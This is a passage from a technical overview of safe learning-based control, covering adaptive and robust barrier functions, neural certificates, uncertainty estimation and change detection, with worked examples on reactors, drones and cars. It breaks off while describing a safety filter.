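The check of a certificate uses the dynamics $f$, so the proof lapses when $f$ changes. Consider the plant

$$s_{t+1} = a\,s_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -0.7\,s_t ,$$

with $V = s^2$. Each step multiplies the state by $a - 0.7$, so $V$ falls whenever that factor lies between $-1$ and 1, which means for any $a$ between $-0.3$ and 1.7. If an engineer certified the controller at $a = 1.2$, each step removed three quarters of $V$. Wear that raises $a$ to 1.6 slows the convergence, but the proof survives. At $a = 1.8$ the same controller makes $V$ grow by 21 per cent a step, and the deviation is ten times as large after 25 steps.

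The same applies to the barrier in the car example. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, is 40 metres from the wall, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, $h$ is 15 metres. If the brakes fade to half their strength, the true value is $-10$ metres and the car can no longer stop in time, but the function in its computer still returns 15. Once the car brakes, $h$ falls instead of staying constant, which reveals the fault too late. A stale certificate can therefore be more dangerous than none if it leads the controller to approach a boundary that has moved.

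### Barriers that allow for a wrong model

One remedy is to build the possible error of the model into the barrier. The reactor from the earlier sections, $\dot x = ax + u$, shows how. Let damage begin at $x = 2$, so that $h = 2 - x$, and let $\hat a$ be the controller's estimate of the unknown $a$. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, choose a control that would keep $h$ from falling if the estimate were right, which here means $u \le -\hat a x$. They pair it with an adaptation law, here $\dot{\hat a} = \Gamma x$, under which the quantity

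$$H = h - \frac{(a-\hat a)^2}{2\Gamma}$$

can never fall. The error in $\hat a$ can make $h$ fall at a rate of up to $(a-\hat a)x$, but the adaptation makes the last term rise at exactly that rate. It follows that

$$h(t) \ge h(0) - \frac{(a-\hat a(0))^2}{2\Gamma} \qquad \text{for all } t \ge 0 .$$

Suppose the reactor starts at $x = 0.5$ with an estimate that is too low by 3, and $\Gamma = 3$. With $u = -\hat a x$, the temperature rises until $x$ is exactly 2 and then falls. The argument applies the earlier Lyapunov bound on the tracking error to a margin of safety. It holds during the transient, even if the estimate never becomes correct.

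The weakness of this adaptive barrier function is that the controller may not deliberately approach the boundary at all. An operator who wanted to run the reactor at $x = 1$ could not heat it from 0.5, although the limit is 2. Lopez, Slotine and How remove the restriction in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020). They shrink the safe set to the states with

$$h(x,\hat\theta) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\tilde\vartheta^\top \Gamma^{-1}\tilde\vartheta ,$$

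where $\tilde\vartheta$ is the largest possible error in the parameters, and let the plant approach the edge of this smaller set as an ordinary barrier would. The strip between the two sets absorbs the effect of a wrong estimate.

For the reactor, a largest error of 3 and $\Gamma = 3$ give a working limit of $x = 0.5$. If learning reduces the largest error to 1, the limit rises to 1.83, because the width of the strip depends on the square of the error. Raising $\Gamma$ to 30 without learning has about the same effect. Lopez and colleagues name faster adaptation and a smaller model error as the ways to reduce caution. A large $\Gamma$ has the drawbacks described in the previous section, including a low tolerance of delay.

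Later papers make the method more practical. A drone's motors act on its acceleration, but the barrier depends on its position, so the control input appears only in the second derivative of $h$. *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2022), by Cohen and Belta, handles such systems and reuses stored measurements, so a limited period of excitation is enough to shrink the error. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) extends the idea to discrete time. It can keep a set of all parameter values consistent with the data, which each new measurement can shrink but never enlarge. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) uses the tightened set for a surface-treatment robot.

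The cancellation in $H$ requires $a$ to stay constant, but it can change during lifelong learning. Suppose the controller has learned the reactor's parameter to within 1, and the reactor is running at the relaxed limit of 1.83 when a fresh catalyst makes the estimate wrong by 3. With the same controller, the temperature can now reach 3.3, well past the damage limit. If the controller had learned nothing, the reactor would still have been at 0.5, and its temperature would have risen no higher than 2. To keep the guarantee across such a jump, the designer must allow for the next change when setting the largest error, which makes the controller more cautious between changes.

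### A drone in front of three fans

The adaptive barriers above also assume that the designer knows the form of the model error and lacks only its coefficients. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, drop that assumption. They write the plant as

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x),$$

where $d$ is unknown and may change over time, and train a small neural network on recent flight data to predict it. A separate calculation, which the next section explains, estimates from fresh data how far the prediction may be off. The controller then requires the barrier condition to hold for the worst $d$ within that distance of the prediction. It runs a hundred times a second, while the error bound is renewed ten times a second and the network about twice.

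They tested the method on a 38-gram drone, which flew a figure of eight around two obstacles and had to stay at least a metre from the centre of each. Three box fans blew wind across the course at 7.62 metres a second. In the table, $h$ is negative whenever the drone is too close, and the values are averages over five trials.

| Controller | Lowest $h$ | Time too close | Average distance from obstacles |
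|---|---|---|---|
| Robust barrier, no wind | 0.07 | 0.00% | 0.13 |
| Robust barrier | 0.02 | 0.06% | 0.27 |
| Adaptive barrier, error proportional to position | −0.11 | 53.14% | 0.06 |
| Adaptive barrier, constant error | −0.14 | 53.01% | 0.06 |
| Neural, learning starts after 500 samples | −0.23 | 1.43% | 0.18 |
| Neural, learning starts after 2,400 samples | −0.01 | 0.38% | 0.16 |
| Neural, trained on one earlier flight | −0.03 | 0.41% | 0.14 |
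| Neural, trained on two earlier flights | −0.05 | 1.38% | 0.12 |

With the adaptive barriers, the aircraft spent over half the flight inside the forbidden zone, because neither of their two assumed forms fits a stream of air that covers part of the course. The robust barrier, which allows for a large error, was the safest in the wind, but it kept the aircraft about twice as far from the obstacles and so further from the intended path. The neural barriers fell between the two. Over a flight of 150 seconds, 1.43 per cent is about two seconds and 0.38 per cent is about half a second.

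Their worst-case results look less reassuring. The version that began learning after 500 samples, or roughly four seconds of data, had the lowest $h$ of any controller in the table. If $h$ is the squared distance minus one, as the definition in the simulations would imply, the drone came about 12 centimetres too close, compared with 7 centimetres for the worse of the adaptive barriers. Waiting for 2,400 samples, or 20 seconds, almost eliminated the intrusion.

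Pan and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for their learning controller, but the proof requires limits on how quickly the true error and the trajectory can change, and it yields a wide margin. Their drone flights used a narrower approximation without the guarantee. They also ran simulations in which a force alternately pulled the robot towards an obstacle and pushed it away. The proven version stayed an average of 2.62 metres from the obstacle, compared with 0.36 metres for the approximate version and 1.59 metres for the robust barrier. The proven version was therefore more cautious than the robust barrier, which allowed for the worst case from the start.

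The guarantee's probability also applies to each moment separately, so an error bound that holds with 90 per cent probability at each moment, the level used for the flights, does not make a whole flight safe with 90 per cent probability. In simulation, the bound covered the true error less often than intended during the transient, when the bound matters most. This lasted for roughly the first ten seconds, until the robot had gathered about a thousand samples. Even so, the published averages over ten trials show no violation of the distance limit for any of the simulated neural barriers.

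### Putting the barrier inside the value function

In *Neural Barriers* the certificate stands apart from the task. A designer can instead write safety into the cost, so that the value function certifies both. Satharasi, Ogri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States*, do this by adding a number to the plant's state. For a safe set $h(x) \ge 0$, they define the barrier state

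$$z = \frac{K}{h(x)} - \frac{K}{h(0)} ,$$

which goes to infinity as the plant approaches the boundary. As long as $z$ stays finite, the plant is safe. The cost at each instant includes $z^2$ along with the ordinary deviation and the control effort, and an actor-critic method learns a policy that keeps the total small. Meanwhile, an estimator learns the plant's unknown parameters from stored measurements.

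The proof combines the optimal value function with the squared errors of the parameter estimates, the critic and the actor in a single Lyapunov function. Under the stated assumptions, this function falls until it reaches a small residual level. Because the function includes $z$, the barrier state remains bounded, so the plant stays safe while the controller learns.

The guarantee is local and requires suitable gains. The plant must start close enough to the target, and the learned quantities must start close enough to their ideal values. The designer knows at most upper bounds on these initial errors, so may find it hard to tell whether a given start qualifies. Satharasi and colleagues also assume that the optimal value function is smooth. They tested the method in simulation on a plant with two states and four unknown parameters. The plant steered around a round obstacle of radius 0.5 while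 the parameter errors converged to zero. A rival method based on barrier functions stayed farther from the obstacle. The simulation used $K = 0.01$, so $K/h$ reaches 1 only about 0.01 units from the obstacle, and the cost hardly discourages the policy from passing close by.

Cohen and Belta (2023), in *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*, object to using a learned value function as the safety certificate, because the plant is then provably safe only if the learning converges. Convergence depends on excitation conditions that nobody can verify in practice. They therefore leave safety out of the cost and add to the control signal a term that pushes the plant back as it nears the boundary of the safe set, however poor the learned policy is. The algorithm learns about risky states by evaluating its current model there instead of sending the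 plant.

Satharasi and colleagues answer part of the objection. Their parameter estimator needs excitation only for a limited time, and the computer can check from the stored data whether there has been enough excitation. They also object that Cohen and Belta's stability proof needs a bound on the gradient of the barrier function, which may be hard to obtain near the boundary of the safe set. But in their own proof, safety still depends on the errors of the critic and the actor, the dependence that Cohen and Belta wanted to remove.

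### Enlarging a region of attraction

In an older line of work, a learner extends its own certificate. The controller starts in a small region where a Lyapunov function provably decreases for every model that fits the data. It collects measurements only in that region and uses them to rule out some of the models. If the function also decreases further out for every remaining model, the region grows and the controller can explore more widely.

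The joint in Lippi's experiment, which becomes stiffer for large swings, makes a small example. Without noise and with the control $u = -0.5x$, it obeys

$$x_{t+1} = 0.55\,x_t + q\,x_t^3 ,$$

where the true $q$ is 0.15. The function $x^2$ falls as long as $0.55 + qx^2$ is below 1. If the controller knows only that $q$ lies between 0 and 0.6, it can certify swings up to 0.87 radians. A measurement at $x = 0.8$, inside the certified region, with an error of at most 0.025, then shows that $q$ is at most 0.2. That extends the region to 1.5 radians. Perfect knowledge of $q$ would extend it to 1.73, the true limit for this controller. The same measurement at 0.3 radians would have taught it almost nothing, because the cubic term is too small there. Lippi's network learned from swings of that size and failed on larger ones.

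Dawson and colleagues describe how neural networks came to be used in this work. In 2018, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained a network to identify the states from which a given controller returns the system to its target. Their method expanded the estimated region outwards from the target, taking new training points from near its edge. On a simulated inverted pendulum, it found a larger region than two older methods did. In 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao enlarged the region again by training the controller and the Lyapunov function together. After the plant changes, however, earlier measurements no longer show which models to rule out, and the region may have to shrink before it can grow.

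### Certificates from neural networks

Engineers can compute a quadratic Lyapunov function for any stable linear plant, and convex optimisation finds certificates for some small plants with polynomial dynamics. For other plants they had to guess a suitable formula. A neural network can represent almost any continuous function, so researchers began to search for certificates by training one. If every condition has the form $c_i(s) \le 0$, the training minimises

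$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max\big(c_i(s_j),\,0\big)$$

over $N$ sampled states $s_j$, with weights $w_i$. A condition adds to the loss only at the samples where it fails. Nobody has to label the samples, since the conditions themselves show what is wrong. In a demonstration by Dawson and colleagues, a network with two layers of 64 units learned a control Lyapunov function for a pendulum from 10,000 samples. A larger network learned a barrier from 100,000 samples for a satellite that had to stay within a range of distances from another.

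A loss of zero shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. If they fail on 0.001 per cent of the state space, ten thousand random samples have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the region where they fail, and the plant may still pass through it. Dawson and colleagues describe several ways to extend the result from the samples to the whole state space.

Testing the certificate conditions at random points takes the least computation. If they hold with some margin at many points, they probably hold nearly everywhere. This assurance is only probabilistic, and the bounds tend to be loose.

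A more rigorous method checks the condition on a grid of states. If the quantity that must be negative changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a value below $-L\tau$ at a grid point proves the condition for every state within $\tau$ of that point. The proof is exact, but the grid becomes unmanageable in high dimensions. At 100 points per axis, the grid has 10,000 points for a pendulum with two state variables and a trillion for a satellite with six.

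In the third approach, a solver searches systematically for a state that violates a condition of the certificate. If it finds one, that state is added to the training set and the network is retrained. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid. The search also improves the training, but the computation it requires typically grows exponentially with the size of the network. Dawson and colleagues reported in 2022 that one such method had been demonstrated only on networks of 16 neurons.

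Even a completed search proves something only about the model, so a neural network's certificate may no longer hold when the plant changes. Verifying a new certificate takes time, and the plant has to be controlled meanwhile. A quicker option is to keep the old function and learn only the error in its predicted rate of change. Dawson and colleagues report that Choi, Castañeda and colleagues did this for a simulated two-legged walker with 14 state variables after changing the mass and inertia of its limbs. The walker adapted successfully, but the proof then depended on the accuracy of the correction, which was learned from data.

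### Safety critics

Some reinforcement learners use a safety critic, a second value network that estimates how likely the plant is to fail later if the learner takes a given action now. The learner rejects actions for which the estimate is too high. An exact estimate would be a certificate much like the reachability value, but the network only approximates the probability of failure from the failures and near-failures in its training data.

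Failures are rare in a working machine, so their rate is hard to estimate. After 300 uneventful passes through a state, a failure rate of 1 per cent per pass is still barely plausible. A critic that corrects its estimates as slowly as the earlier learner, which needed ten falls, is most likely to be wrong just after the plant changes.

The identity for the cost-to-go shows what is missing. Suppose an estimate $\hat J$ of a policy's undiscounted cost-to-go is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. Then

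$$\hat J(s_{t+1}) - \hat J(s_t) \le -c_t + 2\varepsilon ,$$

so $\hat J$ still falls wherever a step costs more than $2\varepsilon$. With a cost of at least $s^2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, that holds for all deviations above 0.2. An approximate value function can therefore prove that the plant returns to the neighbourhood of its target, provided somebody can supply $\varepsilon$ for every state. Ordinary training measures the error only on states the plant has visited. An engineer with a trustworthy model can still treat a trained critic as a candidate and check its one-step condition by the methods above. Without that check, a low estimated risk may mean only that the critic has not yet seen the failure.

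## Measuring uncertainty and acting cautiously

A safety critic may assign a low risk to a state because the state is safe or because the plant has rarely been in it. To tell the two apart, the controller needs an estimate of how far off each prediction may be. For the reactor, it could store "$a$ lies between 0 and 5" instead of "$a$ is 2.5".

Predictions go wrong for two reasons. Noise, such as gusts and sensor errors, stays the same however much data the controller collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. Suppose an engineer estimates a constant by averaging $n$ measurements, each with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The next measurement will then differ from the estimate with variance

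$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} ,$$

where the first term is noise and the second is epistemic. After four measurements the second term makes up a fifth of the total, and after a hundred about 1 per cent.

A controller can reduce epistemic uncertainty by measuring, but it has to withstand noise for as long as it runs. Srinivasan, Panse and Chou (2026) argue in *Planning to Learn* that a controller is needlessly conservative if it permanently guards against the worst possible mass or friction, because it could have learned the value. The opposite mistake is to treat noise as something to learn, which makes the controller correct for gusts that have already passed.

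### Four ways to express uncertainty

The most literal method keeps the set of all parameter values that fit the data so far. Suppose the controller can measure the reactor's rate of change $\dot x$ with an error of at most 0.1. Since $a = (\dot x - u)/x$, a measurement at deviation $x$ determines $a$ to within $0.1/x$. The controller starts with the interval from 0 to 5 for $a$. A measurement at $x = 0.1$ gives $0.8 \pm 1$, so $a$ is at most 1.8. Another at $x = 0.08$ gives $-0.5 \pm 1.25$, which lowers the upper limit to 0.75. At $x = 0.01$, the error in $a$ could be as much as 10 either way, which is too large for the measurement to be useful.

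The set is certain to contain the true value if the model has the right form, the noise never exceeds its bound and the parameter stays constant. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) proves that, with enough excitation, such a set shrinks to the true parameters with probability 1. If the noise bound is too small, the set may exclude the true value without warning.

A Gaussian process doesn't require the engineer to know the form of the unknown function. For each state $x$ it gives a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, where

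$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_x .$$

Here $k$ is the kernel, $k_x$ lists the similarity of $x$ to each state in the data, $K$ holds the similarities among those states, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from them. The band $\mu(x) \pm \beta\sigma(x)$ contains the true function with a probability that the engineer sets through $\beta$. Schoellig and colleagues list the assumptions as a Gaussian prior with a chosen kernel and independent, identically distributed noise. A kernel that is too smooth makes the band too narrow. They also warn that Bayesian linear regression, a simpler relative that fits the weights of a fixed list of functions, becomes overconfident if the list is wrong.

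An ensemble is a group of neural networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Their predictions usually agree near the training data and spread out elsewhere, so the controller uses the spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A small spread doesn't guarantee accuracy, because all the networks can make the same mistake. In Lippi's joint, the cubic stiffness contributes 0.004 at a swing of 0.3 radians and 0.5 at 1.5 radians. An ensemble of nearly linear models trained on the small swings would agree closely at 1.5 radians but miss the cubic term. In the overview by Schoellig and colleagues, ensembles measure the error of a learned model, and an added component, such as a barrier function, provides safety.

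Conformal prediction puts an error bound around any model, however inaccurate, and doesn't require Gaussian noise. The controller sorts its last 99 prediction errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the bound for the next one. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the bound with a probability of at most 10 per cent. Pan and colleagues bound their neural network's error this way. The 10 per cent is an average, so the bound may fail much more often in one windy corner of the course. A change in the plant also breaks exchangeability, because the errors after it tend to be larger than those before.

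### From uncertainty to caution

The simplest way to use an uncertainty estimate is to choose an action that works for every possibility it allows. If $a$ lies between 0 and 5, a gain of 6 gives the reactor's deviation the dynamics $\dot x = (a - 6)x$, so it shrinks at a rate of at least 1 per minute for any $a$ in that range. By contrast, the adaptive gain that started from zero let the deviation climb from one degree to thirty when $a$ was 3.

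The price depends on the true value. Starting from $x_0$, the total control effort is

$$\int_0^\infty u^2\,dt = \frac{k^2 x_0^2}{2(k-a)} .$$

If $a$ is 0.5, a gain of 6 requires a control effort of $3.3\,x_0^2$. Once the two measurements above have lowered the upper limit on $a$ to 0.75, the controller can reduce the gain to 1.75, which lowers the control effort to $1.2\,x_0^2$ and raises the tolerable delay from 15 to 46 seconds. If $a$ is 3, the cautious gain of $k = 6$ minimizes the control effort.

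Caution here means applying a larger control input, because the plant could otherwise diverge, but it means applying a smaller one when the actuator's strength is uncertain. The earlier plant $x_{t+1} = x_t + b u_t$ became unstable when the controller used an outdated $b$. If $b$ is known only to lie between 1 and 2.5 and the controller applies $u_t = -c\,x_t$, then $c = 0.57$ gives the best worst-case result, with at most 43 per cent of the deviation remaining after each step for every $b$ in the range.

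A less strict method includes uncertainty in the objective the controller minimizes, without requiring safety for every possibility. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) penalizes tracking errors more heavily as the variance of the model's prediction grows. It uses model predictive control, in which the computer repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first step of each plan. The heavier penalty influences the plan but sets no limit on the error.

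### Planning with learning still to come

A worst-case planner that uses only today's parameter set assumes that it will know no more at the end of the plan than at the beginning. A drone about to cross an unknown wind would have to leave room for every possible wind along the entire path, although it could measure the wind within the first few steps. The October 2026 method of Srinivasan and colleagues, called A-SLS, includes the learning that is certain to happen on the way. It starts from a model in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and the command, plus one term proportional to the unknown parameters $\theta$ and another proportional to the disturbance $w_t$. Each component of $w_t$ lies between $-1$ and 1. The possible parameters form a zonotope, a symmetric set of the form $\hat\theta_t + G_t z$ with each component of $z$ between $-1$ and 1. After a measurement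 the estimator moves the centre $\hat\theta_t$ towards the new data, and the matrix that fixes the set's size becomes

$$G_{t+1} = \big[\,(I - K_t\Pi_t)\,G_t \;\;\; K_t W_t\,\big].$$

$\Pi_t$ selects the parameters that the measurement reveals, $W_t$ describes how much disturbances can corrupt that measurement, and $K_t$ is the weight on the new data. None of these depends on the measured value, so the planner can compute how much uncertainty will remain at each point of a candidate path before the plant moves.

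With a single parameter, the half-width of the set is the sum of the absolute entries of $G$. Suppose it starts at 1 and the disturbance can shift each measurement by up to 0.5. The method's formula gives a weight of 0.8, so the first measurement reduces the half-width to $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. A second measurement reduces it to 0.56, but no number of measurements can guarantee less than 0.5, because a disturbance that stays at its limit has the same effect on the measurements as a different parameter value.

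The next step is the reachable tube, the set of states the plant could occupy at each future time. The disturbance that pushes the plant also corrupts the estimate, so adding separate worst cases for the two would count it twice. A-SLS instead treats the estimate as part of the state and traces every deviation from the planned path back to its origins:

$$\Delta_k = M_{k,\xi}\,\xi_0 + \sum_{j<k} M_{k,j}\,w_j ,$$

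where $\xi_0$ is the initial parameter error, scaled to lie between $-1$ and 1, and the matrices $M$ include the effects of feedback and learning. Taking the worst $\xi_0$ and the worst $w_j$ gives the width of the tube, and the planner keeps the path at least that far from every limit. For a nonlinear plant it adds a bound on the error of the linear approximation.

In simulations of a simple car, learning reduced the tube's volume to 18 per cent of what it was without learning when the unknown parameters acted through the same channels as the controls, and to 53 per cent when they acted through other channels. In Srinivasan and colleagues' tests of the full method, the car always stayed inside the tube, even under disturbances chosen to be as harmful as possible. Without the bound on the linear approximation, containment fell to 97.8 per cent under those disturbances in the harder case.

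The planner can also choose a path for the information it will provide. A simulated drone had to fly between two points at a height of 0.4 metres in an unknown wind, with disturbances that weakened higher up. When Srinivasan and colleagues added a penalty for noisy measurements, the planned path climbed into the calmer air. The detour reduced the average tracking error from 2.5 to 0.9 centimetres.

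With a planner that learned, a simulated four-legged robot with 61 state variables and unknown damping in eight joints stayed up and avoided an obstacle in 38 of 40 runs. With the same planner but no learning, it remained stable in 24. Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately let the model errors exceed the assumed bounds, so the result is evidence that the method is robust rather than that its guarantee holds.

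In a hardware test, a 35-gram Crazyflie drone had to learn how much acceleration its rotors produced. The true value was 12.26, but the estimate began at 13.5, within a range of 11.5 to 15.5, so the first thrust commands were too weak and the drone lost height. The estimate converged after about 0.55 seconds, and the drone recovered and reached its goal in all 15 runs. The final range had a half-width of about 1.1 (converted from the published figure), down from 2, so the estimate was much more accurate than the method could guarantee.

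Keeping every value that is consistent with the data, as in the reactor example, would shrink the set faster because it benefits from lucky measurements. In one simulation, the resulting set was about a tenth as wide. However, a planner cannot count on lucky measurements in advance.

In all these tests, the controller started without knowing a parameter, which stayed fixed during each run. The proof assumes that $\theta$ stays constant over the planning horizon.

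### Bounding the probability of failure

Some disturbances have no firm limit, and then no action is safe in the worst case. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, bound a probability instead. Let $\Psi_k$ be the probability that the plant stays in its safe set for the next $T$ steps under a nominal policy, averaged over the controller's current distribution for the unknown parameter. The controller may choose only actions with

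$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Psi_{k+1}] - \Psi_k}{\Delta t} \ge -c\,\big(\Psi_k - (1-\varepsilon)\big), \qquad 0 \le c \le 1 ,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable risk. This is the barrier condition with a probability in place of a distance. If $\Psi_0$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$ and every action satisfies the condition, the expected value of $\Psi_k$ never falls below $1-\varepsilon$.

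The theorem's bound applies to the average over runs, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it still holds if one run in ten is certain to be unsafe and the other nine are safe. The calculation also uses the controller's distribution for the parameter, so the probability is wrong if that distribution is wrong. A lifelong controller runs for many periods of $T$ steps, and the theorem does not bound the total risk over all of them.

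Wang and colleagues simulated a car keeping its lane on an icy road of unknown friction. Two other predictive controllers failed to stay in the lane when they planned 10 steps (two seconds) ahead, but succeeded with 20. The car with the certificate stayed above the required safety probability of 0.9 at every planning length, because $\Psi$ already includes the long-term risk.

A broader test covered 108 combinations of road, starting estimate, sensor noise and lane width. Wang and colleagues classed a combination as infeasible if every method had a safety probability below 0.3, which left 37 feasible ones. The certificate reached its target in all 37, at speeds similar to the other methods. It did not help in the other 71 because the car was not safe enough at the start for the theorem to apply, which may also be true of a car that meets ice at speed.

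### Narrow bounds after an abrupt change

The friction estimator in these tests shows what can go wrong when the plant changes. It combines a Gaussian estimate of variance $\sigma^2$ with a measurement of noise variance $\bar\sigma^2$, and the new variance is

$$\frac{\bar\sigma^2\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2+\sigma^2} .$$

The updated variance is always smaller than $\sigma^2$ and does not depend on the measured value. Suppose the estimate on a dry road is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the sensor noise is 0.3 (both values occur in the tests), and the friction suddenly drops to 0.35. After 36 measurements averaging 0.35, which take 7.2 seconds, the estimate has fallen only halfway, to 0.625. Its standard deviation has shrunk to 0.035, so the true friction is nearly eight standard deviations from the estimate. At its starting speed of 20 kilometres an hour, the simulated car would have travelled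 40 metres by then.

The variance of a Gaussian process and the matrix $G$ of A-SLS do not depend on whether a new measurement agrees with earlier ones. This lets a planner forecast how much a measurement will narrow the bounds, but it also means that a measurement that contradicts all earlier ones narrows them as much as one that agrees.

An interval can go wrong in a similar way. After the two measurements above, the reactor's $a$ lies between 0 and 0.75 and the gain is 1.75. If a fresh catalyst raises $a$ to 10, the next measurement is incompatible with the interval, which at least proves that something has changed. But if $a$ rises to 2 and a measurement gives $1.7 \pm 1$, the measurement overlaps the old interval from 0.7 to 0.75. The controller then has a very precise but wrong estimate of $a$, and a gain too low to stop the temperature from rising.

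A designer can allow for change in advance by widening the set at every step. *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty* (Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) requires the designer to know the greatest rate at which the unknown quantity can change. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019) also widens the set with each step of the prediction. If $a$ can rise by 0.1 a minute, ten minutes without a useful measurement raise its upper limit from 0.75 to 1.75. *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (2019) notes that the stability guarantee becomes weaker, because its bound grows with changes in the parameters as well as with the disturbances. This approach suits gradual change such as wear. To allow for a jump of 7 between two steps, the designer would have to widen the interval by 7 at every step, which would discard what the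 controller has learned.

Change-detection methods keep old data until there is evidence that the plant has changed. At each step, the method of Yadav and colleagues compares the hypothesis that the plant is the same with the hypothesis that it has changed. Under the second hypothesis, it gives the old estimate less weight by multiplying its precision (one divided by the variance) by a factor below 1. The method keeps several possible histories of changes and weights them by how well they fit the data, so a single gust need not cause the controller to discard a good model.

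In the friction example, dividing the precision by 100 would let the next measurement close 73 per cent of the gap instead of 3 per cent. The difficulty is recognising the change. With sensor noise of 0.3, an average measurement on the ice is only 1.8 standard deviations from what the old estimate predicts, and it raises the probability of a change from 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. With noise of 0.05, the same measurement would be conclusive.

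Yadav and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart with a hinged pole, giving the cart a push and reducing both masses by 10 per cent during each run. The cumulative prediction error was 5.8 with change detection and 10.3 without it. On recordings of real drone flights, the method's error was only 1 per cent lower than the best rival's, but the payload did not change during those flights, so there was no abrupt change to detect. They also proved a regret bound, which shows that the total extra prediction error grows in proportion to the number of changes and only logarithmically with time. The bound does not limit the error just after a change.

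The controller also detects a change only after it happens. In a simulation in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026), the dynamics switch at step 300, and a sharp rise in a measure of surprise triggers the update. This surprise is a prediction error, and tracking has already deteriorated by the time it appears.

A controller can adapt without detecting changes if it always discards old data. In *LBA-CBF*, AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) describe a controller that keeps a bank of candidate models and ranks them by their prediction errors over a short window. It then requires the barrier condition to hold for the best model, or for every model within a chosen tolerance of the best. They simulated a drone descending through five gates with an unknown payload, in a wind that reversed three times. The bank held 11,341 models.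 The window covered five steps, so all data from before a reversal was gone a tenth of a second after it. They tested each controller from the same 26 starting points.

| Controller | No collision | Reached goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model bank with short window | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust adaptive barrier | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| L1 adaptive control with barrier | 69% | 92% | 62% |
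| Disturbance observer with barrier | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Worst-case barrier | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the window, because the bank also includes a payload that makes the rotors less effective. The three other adaptive methods cannot represent such a payload, since they treat every model error as an outside force. In tests with a real Crazyflie drone flying past an obstacle in wind from a fan, the method kept the drone out of the forbidden zone in all eight flights, while a fixed model failed in six of eight.

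With a short window, estimates stay imprecise however long the plant remains unchanged. An average of five measurements always has a standard error of 0.45 times the noise, while an average of 500 would have a tenth of that error. AL-Sunni and colleagues found that a window of one step made the ranking depend on a single noisy measurement, while longer windows kept outdated data for longer. Their safety proof requires that the models within the tolerance include one at least as pessimistic as the truth, and they chose the tolerance by experiment.

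Recalibration leaves the model alone and corrects its error bound. With a rolling record of 99 errors and a 10 per cent target, the conformal bound responds only once ten large errors have entered the record. A common refinement adjusts the target $\alpha_t$ itself:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - m_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the intended failure rate and $m_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise. Each failure lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next bound. Summing over $T$ steps gives an average failure rate of $\alpha + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1})/(\lambda T)$. Since $\alpha_t$ stays within a fixed range, the average approaches $\alpha$ for any sequence of errors, including one with abrupt changes. But this is a statement about the long run, and the failures can all fall in the seconds after each change.

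In a real flight by Pan and colleagues, with learning only during operation, the predicted model error closely matched the measured error from 35 seconds onwards.

### What caution costs

With the worst-case barrier in the table, the drone had no collisions because it climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never came back. A large uncertainty set also slows planning. For the simulated four-legged robot of Srinivasan and colleagues, the planner without learning took more than 37 milliseconds in a quarter of its steps, over the 32-millisecond limit. They attribute this to the large parameter set and the larger tracking errors. A controller can thus be so cautious that its commands arrive late, which is also dangerous.

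In other cases permanent caution has only small drawbacks. The reactor needs a gain of 11 from the beginning to withstand the catalyst that raises $a$ to 10. While $a$ is still 3, this gain uses about a quarter more control effort than a gain of 6 and reduces the tolerable delay from 12 to 7 seconds. An engineer with a fast enough sensor and cooling valve could leave the gain at 11 without ever learning $a$.

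## Restricting the controller to a safe set

A permanently high gain protects the reactor by keeping its controller cautious all the time. An engineer can instead let the controller choose its own actions while the reactor is far from danger, and override it only when its next action would leave no safe way to continue. This requires knowing which states have a safe continuation.

Let $S$ be a set of states that are all within the plant's limits. Control theorists call $S$ control invariant if, for every state $s$ in $S$, some permitted action $a$ satisfies

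$$f(s,a) + \eta \in S \quad \text{for every disturbance } \eta \text{ within its assumed bound.}$$

The next state is then also in $S$, so a suitable action exists there too, and this continues for as long as the plant runs. The states in $S$ and the actions that satisfy the condition make up the safe execution set. Each barrier or reachability function described earlier defines a set like $S$, consisting of the states where the function is non-negative.

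A plant can satisfy all its limits now and still have no way to avoid breaking one later, as Schoellig and colleagues point out. The car travelling at 20 metres a second, one metre from a wall, was in this state.

### Checking each action

A safety filter stands between the learner and the plant and repeats four steps:

1. The learner proposes an action $a^L$ for the current state.
2. The filter predicts the next state from its model, allowing for the worst disturbance.
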